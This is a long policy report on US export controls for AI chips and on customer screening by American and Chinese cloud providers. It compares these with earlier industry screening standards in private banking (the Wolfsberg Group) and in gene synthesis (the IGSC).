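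Singapore has been cautious about the license rule. Two ministries said they were studying the details, talking to affected companies and exploring "trusted access for Singapore companies" with the US (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). The exemption for American cloud companies gives the ministries a commercial reason to act quickly.

Malaysia has focused on the movement of chips. Lim reported in March 2025 that the country, under pressure from Washington, was tracking shipments of Nvidia chips through its territory (*Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips*). That July, the trade ministry began requiring a permit to export advanced American AI chips or move them through Malaysia. Constantin reports that in November 2026 the authorities were also checking whether chips imported by Speedmatrix had left the country.

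Malaysia requires owners to get a permit before taking chips out of the country. This can help stop smuggling, but it doesn't make a data center in Johor identify users who log in from Shanghai. The government also has less interest in stopping this remote use, because Chinese tenants help pay for Malaysia's data-center boom and their chips stay in the country. U.S. threats against countries that tolerate evasion may change the government's mind.

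### The agreement between Microsoft and G42

In the United Arab Emirates, a hyperscaler brought the local provider G42 under a detailed security standard before the 2026 rule existed. G42 is an Abu Dhabi group that develops AI, builds data centers and sells cloud services. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser. Members of the US Congress suspected that G42 had close ties to Chinese companies, and in early 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export controls on the group. G42 denied wrongdoing, said it was phasing out Chinese equipment, and sold its investments in China.

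In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that Brad Smith would join G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure. The two companies also accepted binding commitments, called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they had worked out with the American and Emirati governments.

Neither Microsoft nor G42 has published their full agreement. Microsoft has described its main subjects, which include cybersecurity, the physical protection of data centers, export controls, responsible use of AI and KYC checks. The description doesn't specify which documents G42 must collect, how large a stake a shareholder must hold before G42 has to identify them, or how often it must repeat the checks. It is also unclear whether G42 must turn away a customer who has broken no law but would fail Microsoft's own screening.

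Microsoft told Reuters in May 2024 that it could enforce the terms by imposing financial penalties on G42 and taking disputes to arbitration in London. It therefore wouldn't have to rely on Emirati courts to discipline a company whose chairman is one of the country's most powerful officials. Smith's board seat also gives Microsoft some insight into the company. But the results of any inspections aren't public, and Microsoft has a conflict of interest as an enforcer, because it owns part of G42, sells to it, and would lose money if it exposed a breach that led Washington to stop the supply of chips.

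The US government has separate leverage because it has required licenses for advanced chips sent to the Emirates since 2023. In December 2024 Axios reported that Washington had approved chips for a Microsoft-run data center there. As a condition, Microsoft had to keep out staff from arms-embargoed countries and from organizations on the Entity List. Microsoft later said it had received licenses under President Biden for the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips, and that the Trump administration had approved another 60,400 in September 2025.

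Those licenses were for Microsoft's own operations in the Emirates. G42 got investment, Azure's technology and a powerful advocate in Washington from the start, but it had to wait for chips of its own. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. The agreement with Microsoft probably made this easier by giving American officials a record to examine. The much larger AI partnership between the two governments, which President Trump announced when he visited Abu Dhabi that May, also contributed.

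### A contract or a condition on chips

G42 received approval for 35,000 chips 19 months after it accepted Microsoft's terms. By that month, Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 chips, many of them older models, without any comparable agreement. The two cases differed mainly because the US required a license for chips going to the Emirates but generally not for those going to Malaysia or Indonesia. G42 needed to reassure the US government, and a contract with an American company helped it do so. A Malaysian operator with a non-Chinese parent did not need to do this before November 2026.

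This suggests that a hyperscaler's standard won't spread to local providers through commercial contracts alone. A local provider gives up some freedom when it lets Microsoft set rules for its customers, and most would want something valuable in return. Microsoft can offer money and software, but Nvidia's chips were the scarcest thing G42 wanted, and the US government controlled access to them.

A contract between Microsoft and G42 could set rules that an export license can't set as easily, such as rules about surveillance or responsible AI that have nothing to do with who owns a chip. Microsoft also works with G42 every day, so it has a better chance of noticing a problem than an American official who visits once a year. But the contract binds only one local provider, so a customer in Abu Dhabi that G42 turned away could go to another.

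The customer control in the 2026 rule also covers that other provider, but it doesn't address surveillance or small rentals. Megaspeed's order through Aivres suggests that the effectiveness of a condition on chips depends on the checks made by everyone who handles them.

Singapore's request for "trusted access" could lead to a mixture of the two. The US could, for example, approve licenses faster for local operators that verify their customers' parent companies, keep records and let an outside firm inspect them. G42 agreed to broadly similar terms because it wanted chips that the US might refuse to supply, and Singaporean and Malaysian operators are now in a similar position. Under such an arrangement, they might check ownership more strictly than the hyperscalers do.

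## Chinese cloud companies outside China

A company that AWS turns away in Singapore can turn to other large providers there, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Tencent Cloud, none of which follows the American companies' screening policies. How much these three weaken those policies depends on how many of the refused customers they accept and how much computing power they can offer them.

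### Where the Chinese companies operate

Half of Alibaba Cloud's 32 regions are outside China, in 14 countries, according to the company's *Regions and zones*. In February 2026, Tencent Cloud's *Regions and Zones* listed ten regions in nine foreign countries. A region contains one or more availability zones, each roughly one to three large data centers with their own power and cooling.

| Area | Alibaba Cloud zones | Tencent Cloud zones |
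|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia | 16 | 9 |
| Japan and South Korea | 7 | 4 |
| Europe | 7 | 2 |
| Middle East | 4 | 2 |
| United States | 4 | 4 |
| Latin America | 2 | 1 |
| Total outside China | 40 | 22 |

Tencent has since added capacity in Frankfurt, Riyadh and Osaka, and in August Tencent Cloud (2026) announced its first region in Malaysia. Huawei Cloud's *Global Layout* lists 103 zones in 34 regions, including those in China. Huawei also covers places that the other two don't, such as Johannesburg and Santiago. Techzine's *Huawei Cloud gets third Availability Zone in Ireland* reports that more than 7,000 European organizations use Huawei's cloud.

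Market shares are harder to determine by area. Alibaba's 4 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure and Tencent's roughly 2 percent in late 2024 both include sales in China. The World Bank reports an estimate that the United States accounts for 87 percent of global cloud exports, which would leave 13 percent for China, Europe and everyone else. Trade statistics may miss some of what a foreign subsidiary sells from a local data center, so the Chinese companies' share abroad could be somewhat higher.

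### Which countries host whose data centers

*Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) counted the zones that the three American companies and these three Chinese ones had in October 2023. Of the 316 zones in 37 countries and territories outside the United States and mainland China, the American companies had 219 and the Chinese companies had 97, or 31 percent. That share is much larger than the export figure suggests, partly because a nearly empty zone counts as much as a full one.

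Lehdonvirta and colleagues then tested explanations for why some countries host mostly American zones and others mostly Chinese ones. Countries that import more from China than from the United States tend to have more Chinese zones. US allies have more American zones, and countries that have had a military dispute with either power have fewer of that power's zones. The researchers conclude that commercial demand and host governments' choices explain the pattern better than pressure from Washington or Beijing.

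The 37 cases are too few for the statistics to be conclusive. When the researchers allowed for unexplained differences between countries, the links were in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. There are also exceptions, such as the Philippines, which hosts an Alibaba region although its ships have clashed with Chinese vessels in disputed waters.

In 2023, Chinese companies ran every cloud zone in Malaysia and Thailand. In 2025, AWS opened a region in Thailand and Microsoft opened regions in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to S&P Global (2026). A Thai company can now choose between an American and a Chinese cloud in its own country, and does not have to rent abroad if AWS refuses it.

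The same researchers later found AI chips in 132 cloud regions, 26 of them in the United States and 22 in China, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. American companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Even if Chinese companies ran all 22 regions in China, they had at least 17 elsewhere. By the same arithmetic, American companies had at least 61 outside the United States. The census doesn't count the chips in each region, which is the number that matters to a customer with a large AI project.

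### What foreign customers have to show

Alibaba Cloud runs a Chinese website and an international one, with separate accounts. On the Chinese site, customers must verify their identity before buying anything. On the international site, Alibaba Cloud asks for an e-mail address and a mobile number from outside mainland China, and checks identity only "as needed."

Alibaba Cloud's *Overview* lists the main cases in which customers must verify their identity: renting certain services in mainland China, signing contracts online, applying for credit and joining the partner program. Individuals submit a passport or driver's license, and companies submit a business document from the country where they registered. The review takes about three business days.

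Tencent's international site similarly makes verification optional unless the customer wants data centers in mainland China or certain advanced services, according to CloudInsight's *Tencent Cloud International Registration Tutorial*, a guide for users in Taiwan. Huawei also requires real-name checks for services in mainland China.

| | AWS, Azure and Google Cloud | Alibaba Cloud's international site |
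|---|---|---|
| Contact details | E-mail address or existing login; usually a telephone number | E-mail address and a mobile number from outside the mainland |
| Payment | Mainly credit and debit cards | Cards, PayPal or bank transfer, depending on the country |
| Identity documents | Required by AWS in India; elsewhere mostly after suspicious activity | Required for certain mainland services, credit, online contracts and the partner program |
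| Proof of ownership | Not an ordinary sign-up step | Not an ordinary sign-up step |
| Sanctions lists | AWS customers warrant that they and their owners are on no UN, US or EU list | None named in the main agreement |
| Export controls | Customers must respect US rules | Customers must obey export-control law, with no country named |
| Resale | AWS forbids it to ordinary customers | Forbidden to ordinary customers |
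| Suspension | AWS may act at once over security, fraud or legal liability | Alibaba may act at once on similar grounds |

Outside China, the sign-up checks are nearly the same, and the main difference is in the sanctions terms. Alibaba Cloud's international membership agreement of October 2024 requires customers to provide any further information the company requests for compliance purposes, and it allows the company to refuse an account at its discretion. The agreement doesn't require customers to promise anything about sanctions lists.

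The drug-discovery firm with the US-sanctioned owner could therefore truthfully accept Alibaba's agreement, though not AWS's. It would contract with Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary if its address were in Brazil, or with a Dutch subsidiary if it were in Germany. Neither Singapore nor the EU enforces the US list. Alibaba might still turn the firm away, because the US government can sanction foreign companies that help people on its list, and Alibaba has investors, customers and data centers in the United States.

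Huawei has less to lose there, but its choice of countries still shows some caution. In 2024, the list of countries where customers could use Huawei Cloud's international site left out Cuba and Iran, which are under broad US embargoes, but included Libya and Myanmar, where US sanctions are narrower. This is weak evidence of a sanctions policy, because the list also left out India.

### Strict identification with a different list

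A cloud company can identify its customers thoroughly and still accept some that AWS would refuse. For example, a Chinese university on the US Entity List would have to verify its identity on Alibaba's Chinese website before renting anything, but Alibaba's contract doesn't exclude it and Chinese law gives Alibaba no reason to turn it away. AWS may learn less about a new customer from a payment card and a phone verification code, but its contract excludes the university.

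The university could also use its Chinese Alibaba account to rent servers abroad, for example in Frankfurt, because customers of the Chinese site can buy capacity in every Alibaba region except Saudi Arabia. By contrast, an AWS account from Beijing doesn't work outside mainland China.

Under a 2021 law, the Chinese government can also bar organizations in China from dealing with people and companies it has sanctioned, including American arms makers that sell weapons to Taiwan. The same law forbids organizations from carrying out foreign sanctions that discriminate against Chinese citizens or companies. If Alibaba applied the whole US list to its Chinese customers, it could break Chinese law.

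If more countries required identity documents, the two groups of companies would have more similar information about their customers, but they would not necessarily refuse the same people.

### The license rule for Chinese-owned companies

The gap in sanctions terms would matter more for AI if the Chinese companies could buy as many chips as AWS. Since November 17, 2023, sellers have needed a US license to supply advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company operates. The rule covers sales to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary as well as to Alibaba itself.

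For about a year, some exporters were unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied, because the AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed it and the Trump administration had declined to enforce that newer rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on May 31, confirmed that the 2023 requirement was still in effect.

The guidance lets legitimate data-center operators keep using and servicing the chips they already have until further notice, so older Nvidia chips in Chinese-owned regions abroad can stay in service. The requirement covers only destinations outside the United States, so as worded it doesn't apply to chips delivered to Alibaba's or Tencent's data centers in Virginia and Silicon Valley, which are already under American jurisdiction.

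Chinese cloud companies could also rent chips from firms that were allowed to buy them, as Alibaba appears to have done through Megaspeed. Since November 2026, however, large rentals have needed a license too.

### Which chips they offer abroad

The best public list of available chips comes from the OECD's *AI compute*, which queries the systems customers use to order machines from seven cloud companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. The chips range from Nvidia's B300 to its T4 of 2018, which can run AI models but is too weak to train large ones. They also include the A800, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, and Tencent's own Zixiao C100. But the list combines all seven companies and doesn't separate chips in China from those abroad. It doesn't yet cover Huawei, which probably offers the most Chinese-made chips.

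Huawei builds its AI services on its own Ascend chips, and in 2026 Huawei Cloud announced the global launch of a service that rents out AI clusters. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, performs about 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 12,500, about four-fifths of an H100's. Huawei makes up for this by linking more chips together. A system of 384 has a peak speed of about 300 petaflops, compared with 180 for a rack of 72 GB300s, but uses several times as much electricity.

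Chinese hardware can therefore train large models, but customers still have reasons to avoid it. Most AI software runs best on Nvidia chips, and adapting it takes time. In May 2025 the US government warned that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made in breach of its export rules, and that companies using them risked penalties. A bank in Bangkok that does business in New York might decide that a cheaper cluster isn't worth the risk.

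Supply is probably the bigger constraint. China has too few advanced chips for its own AI companies, and a chip that Huawei installs in Johannesburg isn't available in Shenzhen. Alibaba's cluster of 10,000 Zhenwu chips, which the company designed, is in Guangdong, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, counting chips made there, compared with 72 percent in the United States.

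Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI chips, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. If a tenth of these were in foreign regions and open to renters, the Chinese clouds would have about 100,000 to offer abroad. The three American companies have around 8.5 million, excluding what Google uses itself. The one-tenth share is only an assumption, but even if the share were half, the American companies would have about 17 times as many.

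A foreign customer could also log in to a cluster in China itself, since Alibaba sells mainland capacity through its international site after an identity check. The customer would then compete with Chinese AI companies for the same scarce chips, and its data would be subject to Chinese law.

### Where refused customers go

On one view, American screening mostly shifts customers to Chinese companies. A customer whom AWS refuses opens an account with Alibaba or Tencent and pays about as much. Refusals then cost the American companies sales without denying anyone computing power.

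For websites, storage and small AI jobs, this is quite plausible. The Chinese companies have regions in many of the same cities, their sign-up is just as quick, and at least Alibaba's main agreement doesn't mention US sanctions lists. A customer who wants eight chips doesn't need Alibaba to have a large stock of them. Tencent Cloud says its international client base doubled in 2025, although it doesn't say how many of the new clients had been refused by an American company. Chinese companies expanding abroad could account for much of the growth.

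The known cases give this view little support. Nayara went to an Indian company for e-mail, and Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move to AWS. Funnull kept returning to Amazon and Microsoft after they closed its accounts, probably because other network operators hesitate to block addresses that so many honest businesses use. The Chinese institutions in the 2024 tenders could use Alibaba in China but still paid intermediaries for AWS. After pressure from the US government, TikTok announced in 2021 that it would leave Alibaba Cloud for AWS outside China.

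However, these customers attracted attention because of their dealings with American companies. If AWS quietly refused a firm and Tencent accepted it, the case would be unlikely to appear in a newspaper or court file, so the lack of examples is weak evidence of how often this happens.

Refusals could also gradually reduce developers' dependence on American software. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim argued that easy access to American clouds keeps AI developers dependent on that software and gives them less reason to build alternatives that Washington can't oversee. If so, each refusal gives a customer a reason to make its programs work on Ascend chips, which will make the move easier for the next refused customer.

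The opposing view is that the Chinese companies have too few chips for large AI training, so a developer who loses access to thousands of chips at AWS has no equivalent to move to. The license rules and Epoch AI's figures support this. Alibaba's apparent need to rent from Megaspeed does too, since companies with plenty of their own chips don't usually sign such contracts.

But the Megaspeed records also show how many chips a Chinese cloud company could get abroad before the rules tightened. If the agreement for 2,248 H200 servers went through, it gave Alibaba about 18,000 chips (at the usual eight per server), nearly nine times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Nobody outside the companies knows whether Alibaba wanted the chips for cloud customers or for its own Qwen models. The chips would have helped someone AWS had refused only if they were for cloud customers.

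On present evidence, a customer refused by an American cloud company can probably find a Chinese replacement if its needs are modest, but probably not if it needs to do a large AI training run. This limits the damage to American screening of large training runs, the use of AI that most worries governments. It is less reassuring for sanctions, because a sanctioned trading company is far more likely to need e-mail and a database than 10,000 chips.

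### Data that would settle it

The most useful figures would come from AWS, Microsoft and Google. If they reported how many customers they refuse each year, by reason and size of request, researchers could see how many need another provider. A follow-up a few months later could show how many had moved to a Chinese cloud, gone to a local operator or given up.

Researchers could test part of this without the companies' help by tracking websites' IP addresses, as Silent Push did with Funnull. They could take all the companies that the US sanctioned in a given year, record where their websites were hosted before each announcement, and check again six months later. If many had moved from American to Chinese hosts, that would suggest that refusals by American companies send customers to Chinese ones, at least for ordinary hosting. The method wouldn't work for AI training, which leaves no such public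 record.

Data are missing on how many AI chips each Chinese company has in each foreign region and how many of them outsiders can rent. The OECD records which chip models are available but not how many, and Epoch AI estimates ownership only for Chinese customers as a group. Rental prices would be a partial substitute. If eight-chip servers in Alibaba's Singapore region became much more expensive or sold out after the November rule while AWS's prices there held steady, scarcity would be the likely reason.

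The US government will soon have some of the answer, as data centers with large Chinese customers apply for licenses under the November rule. If the Bureau of Industry and Security published how many chips those applications covered and how many it approved, outsiders could estimate how much capacity Chinese cloud companies had rented abroad and how much they kept.

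## Earlier industry standards in banking and gene synthesis

AWS and Alibaba Cloud ask foreign customers for similar details. In two other industries, rival companies met and wrote common rules for checking customers. A group of global banks published theirs in October 2000, and five makers of synthetic DNA did so in November 2009. Governments already required some of what the banks promised, but most still don't require what the DNA companies do.

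### Why the banks wrote common rules

Governments acted first in banking. Since 1970 the United States has made banks keep records and report large transactions. In 1989 the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that writes standards against money laundering. Its 40 recommendations of 1990 called on countries to make banks identify their customers. Although the recommendations aren't a treaty, experts from other member countries examine how well each country follows them. In 2000 the FATF began publishing the names of countries that fell short.

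National laws still differed. In *The private sector become active*, Pieth and Aiolfi (2003) describe a patchwork of regulations that didn't effectively prevent the laundering of drug money. A bank that served one wealthy family from New York, Zurich and the Bahamas had to follow three sets of rules, and the family could choose the office that required the least information.

Private banking, which manages wealthy people's money, was also getting bad publicity. In November 1999 a US Senate subcommittee examined how Citibank had moved tens of millions of dollars for Raúl Salinas, the brother of a former Mexican president.

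Outsiders brought the banks together. They included the anti-corruption group Transparency International, the Swiss law professor Mark Pieth, and Stanley Morris, a former head of the US financial intelligence unit. The organizers invited the banks that held the most money for private clients, so that the rules would cover much of the market from the start. According to *The Wolfsberg Group* (Aiolfi and Bauer, 2012), the early meetings were hesitant, even awkward, because private bankers are discreet and regulators had always set the standards. The breakthrough came when the banks agreed to show each other their internal KYC rules and condense them into one document. Specialists from the banks drafted it at Château Wolfsberg in Switzerland, which gave the group its name.

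Aiolfi and Bauer's chapter comes from the Basel Institute on Governance, which helped found the group, so it probably presents the banks' motives favorably. Even so, they admit it is unclear whether the banks and the campaigners wanted the same thing.

### What the principles asked for

Under the Wolfsberg principles, a bank would try to accept only clients whose wealth had a legitimate source. It would identify the money's real owners and take extra care with "politically exposed persons," meaning senior officials, their families and their close associates. At the time, the laws of several countries didn't adequately cover either of these last two measures.

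The most novel part was that each bank would apply the principles in all its subsidiaries, including those in offshore centers, which is de facto harmonization in the full sense. A client in the Bahamas would face questions that Bahamian law might not require, because a bank headquartered in New York or Zurich had publicly promised to ask them.

| Date | Text | Who wrote it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
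| 1990 | 40 Recommendations | FATF | Basic identification of customers |
| October 2000 | Principles for private banking | Wolfsberg banks | Beneficial owners, officials, subsidiaries worldwide |
| October 2001 | *Customer Due Diligence for Banks* | Basel Committee of bank supervisors | KYC at banks generally |
| October 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | US Congress | Foreign clients of private banks; foreign banks' accounts |
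| 2002 | Principles for correspondent banking | Wolfsberg banks | Banks' checks on one another |
| 2003 | Revised 40 Recommendations | FATF | Beneficial owners, officials, foreign banks' accounts |

Aiolfi and Bauer say the banks based the principles on the more advanced national laws, so these dates don't mean that the states simply copied rules the banks had written. The banks had taken the stricter rules of some countries and applied them everywhere, much as exporters do in Bradford's theory. The attacks of September 11, 2001 would also have led governments to tighten the rules without the Wolfsberg Group.

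The industry's influence is clearer in the "risk-based approach," under which a bank spends most of its effort on its riskiest customers. The group discussed this idea with regulators at one of their first meetings. The FATF later invited the group to name a co-chair for a joint working group on the subject, and then made the approach part of its recommendations. In their filings on the US government's customer-identification proposal, cloud companies asked for similar freedom, but they had no common text to offer in the proposal's place.

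### How the questionnaire spread

A bank in Nairobi that wants to send dollars usually keeps an account at a large bank in New York, which makes the payment for it. This is called correspondent banking. The New York bank has never met the Nairobi bank's customers and has to rely on that bank's checks on them, so it asks how the bank operates.

Before a standard form existed, a small bank might answer slightly different questions from each of its correspondents. In 2002 the Wolfsberg banks called for an international registry, and the publisher Bankers' Almanac then launched one with their help. A bank files its license, annual reports, details of its directors and a completed Wolfsberg questionnaire on money laundering with the registry, where other banks can look them up.

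The Wolfsberg Group's correspondent-banking questionnaire could reach banks that had no part in writing it, because a small bank had good reason to fill it in if it might lose access to dollars by refusing. By 2020 the group, which then had thirteen members, was issuing material for the questionnaire in Japanese and Spanish.

One reform went further because the banks could build it into their shared technology. Messages that moved money between banks often left out the customer on whose behalf a bank was paying. The group worked with SWIFT, the network that carries these messages, on formats that, from 2009, showed more information. This reform was harder to neglect than a questionnaire, which a bank can fill in carelessly, because a bank can't easily use a different message format from everyone else.

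### Whether bank screening became uniform

The Wolfsberg Group had no system for monitoring its members or punishing those that broke its principles, according to Aiolfi and Bauer, though bank supervisors could punish members under national law. In December 2012 HSBC, a member, agreed to pay $1.9 billion to US authorities and admitted to failures that had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. Although the principles applied worldwide, HSBC's American bank had put Mexico in its lowest risk category and hadn't properly checked HSBC's own Mexican subsidiary.

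The FATF's standards also cover firms that set up companies for clients. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested compliance by posing as customers and e-mailing thousands of these firms in more than 180 countries. Nearly half of the replies didn't ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens were stricter on average than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The experiment shows that firms can ignore a standard that their own country helped write, although it didn't test banks.

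Banks have sometimes been more alike in turning away customers they consider risky than in how they check customers. In 2013 Barclays, a Wolfsberg member, told many money-transfer companies in Britain that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the largest sender of money to Somalia, where many families lived on payments from relatives abroad and there were hardly any other banking links. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction in London, as Nayara later sought to do in Delhi, and Barclays eventually gave it time to make other arrangements.

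The effects also reached whole countries. Several banks in Belize lost their main American correspondents in 2015 and 2016. Worldwide, the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to a committee of central banks that monitors payments, although the value of payments rose. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, three quarters of the large international banks said they had been cutting correspondent relationships.

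Banks dropped customers such as small Caribbean banks mainly because they feared fines like HSBC's and earned little revenue from these customers to pay for the checks they required. The Wolfsberg principles played a smaller part. In October 2014 the FATF warned banks to judge customers case by case instead of dropping whole groups. But a standard that lets banks adjust their effort to the risk also lets them decide that a risky customer isn't worth the effort. A cloud company could turn away small customers for the same reason if they come from a country where it is hard to check who owns them.

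### How the DNA companies came to agree

A laboratory can order custom DNA by sending a company the sequence it wants. In 2002, scientists in New York State showed that someone could make live poliovirus from DNA ordered this way, without starting from an existing virus. In 2006, a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to order a harmless fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London. The fragment had 78 of the genome's roughly 185,000 base pairs.

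Gene synthesis companies also worried that an ordinary order might make them accomplices to a crime. In 2004 Congress had outlawed making the smallpox virus without permission, with a sentence of 25 years to life. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably included the one in the smallpox vaccine. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) report in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that seven companies formed a consortium in 2006, partly to lobby for more sensible rules. The consortium relied on volunteers and became inactive.

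A group founded by five German companies then drafted a code of conduct that called for human experts to review suspicious orders. In mid-2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper method, in which software alone would compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences. The journal Nature called this a "standards war." Critics said the cheaper method was weaker than the screening many companies already did, and its backers had withdrawn it by September.

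On November 19, 2009, GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol was very similar to the German group's. Both proposals were public, so critics could compare them and embarrass the companies behind the laxer one. Cloud customers and researchers can't compare sanctions screening this way, because AWS, Microsoft and Google don't publish their methods.

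### How the consortium screens orders

Members check both the DNA and the buyer. Software compares each order with a database of regulated pathogens and with a large public collection such as GenBank. It also translates the order into the proteins the DNA would produce and looks for dangerous ones. A human expert reviews any match and accepts the order, rejects it or asks for more information about the customer.

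Every customer gives an institution's name, a shipping address, a country, a telephone number and an e-mail address, and the company compares the name with national lists. This is little more than AWS asks for. But a customer who orders DNA from a regulated pathogen also has to explain the intended use, and the company verifies the customer independently. Since 2017, IGSC members have promised to supply such sequences only to genuine laboratories. IGSC's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Updates Screening Protocols for Synthetic DNA Products* (2018) says members supply only validated end users, not distributors or resellers. The 2024 version of the protocol allows members to sell regulated sequences to resellers that identify the end users.

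A cloud company could copy the two levels of checking, but it would need a different trigger. It mostly sees how many chips a customer rents, whereas a DNA company can read what the customer wants to make. The trigger would therefore have to be based on quantity, as it is in the US rule of November 2026.

Customers in both industries can also avoid scrutiny by splitting their orders. Someone can order short pieces of a virus from several DNA companies and join them, and a Chinese company can divide a large chip rental among several cloud providers. In 2004 the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would look for related orders at different DNA companies. A similar clearinghouse could look for split chip rentals, but competing cloud providers would have to share information about their best customers.

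### The 80 percent figure

The consortium says its members have about 80 percent of the market, a figure that has been suspiciously stable since 2009. That year, the trade magazine GEN reported that the five founders produced 80 percent of all synthesized genes. In 2018 the consortium claimed approximately 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, without showing a calculation. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, from 2026, reports that the consortium's 36 members have about 80 percent of the global market.

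Genes produced, capacity and market share are different measures. The consortium's membership had also grown sevenfold. Its share could have stayed the same if outsiders grew as fast as members did, but people may also have been repeating an old number. A safer conclusion is that the consortium includes most of the large producers.

*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites an expert estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. That figure may come from subtracting the members' 80 percent share from 100 percent. If so, it assumes that members screen every order and non-members screen none.

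Some companies outside the consortium screen, since anyone can follow the published protocol. But the Center for Health Security (2025), at Johns Hopkins University, says some American companies and many foreign ones skip screening to save money, which lets them undercut those that pay for it. Little is known about how outsiders work, because few of them talk to researchers. For *Screening State of Play*, researchers contacted 56 DNA providers and other organizations. Only 18 took part, including 14 members and the consortium itself.

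Membership doesn't guarantee a good check either. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 of them, including consortium members, shipped the DNA.

### Which clauses governments took over

The US government published its first draft guidance on November 27, 2009, eight days after the consortium's protocol. Officials had been working on the subject since 2007, so they are very unlikely to have copied the protocol. The companies had also consulted the FBI and two US departments for more than three years, according to IGSC's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, so both texts probably came out of the same discussions.

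Later clauses are easier to trace.

| Provision | Industry text | US government text | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen orders and customers | German group's code and IGSC protocol, November 2009 | Draft guidance, November 2009 | Industry, by days |
| Keep records for eight years | IGSC, 2009 | Guidance, 2010; policy, 2026 | Industry |
| Sell dangerous sequences only to "bona fide" users | IGSC, 2017 | Guidance, 2023 | Industry |
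| Screen dangerous sequences from unregulated organisms | IGSC, 2024, to align with the guidance | Guidance, 2023 | Government |
| Tie research funding to screened DNA | Not within companies' power | Advisory board, 2006; framework, 2024; policy, 2026 | Government |

The US government and the companies both adopted an eight-year rule, but this doesn't show that either copied the other. The government said it chose eight years because of the time limit for prosecuting people who illegally possess biological agents, and the companies may have based their rule on the same law. The phrase "bona fide" is better evidence of borrowing, since Epstein and colleagues trace it from the consortium's 2017 protocol to the government's 2023 guidance. The influence reversed in 2024, when the consortium rewrote its protocol to fit the government's new texts.

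The Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) was voluntary, and nothing stronger replaced it for more than a decade. Executive Order 14110, which led to the proposal that cloud companies report AI training, also required federally funded scientists to buy DNA from companies that screen. President Trump revoked the order and in May 2025 ordered a replacement for the DNA rule, but not for the cloud reports.

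The replacement policy came out on November 5, 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the single units of DNA or RNA) with software approved by the US standards agency NIST. NIST will also test suppliers by posing as an attacker. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and an institution that violates it can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

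The DNA rule may have survived partly because large manufacturers wanted a law. They already paid for screening, and their cheaper rivals didn't. AWS, by contrast, would have had to start asking for owners' names while Alibaba carried on as before. The pandemic also helped the DNA rule by making the risk easy for politicians of both parties to understand.

### How far the American and European rules reach

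The 2026 policy does not require suppliers to screen orders from privately funded buyers. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science, quotes the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt as hoping that companies will now screen everyone. That would be a fairly pure case of de facto harmonization, since companies would extend a rule for some customers to all of them.

In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) expect a similar effect abroad. They estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases, and argue that US rules could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the United States. Two large Chinese companies, BGI and Tsingke, have already joined the consortium, although China has no national screening policy.

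A figure of half is probably too optimistic for the current policy, which covers only federally funded buyers. A supplier could screen only their orders. Software can screen every order cheaply, but experts still have to review the matches, so a company could save money on review by checking fewer customers. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the private market, but neither has become law.

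The European Commission proposed a stricter rule in December 2025. Its Biotech Act would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen. Member states would audit these businesses, and fines could reach 5 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027. Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024, in DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). Companies that follow it must ask regular customers to update their details every 18 months.

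Customer screening standards for gene synthesis have become more alike. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares the consortium's protocol with British guidance, US requirements and an international technical standard, and finds that all call for identifying every customer and requiring more of those who order dangerous sequences. The European proposal would adopt the industry's basic practice and add penalties that a voluntary consortium can't impose.

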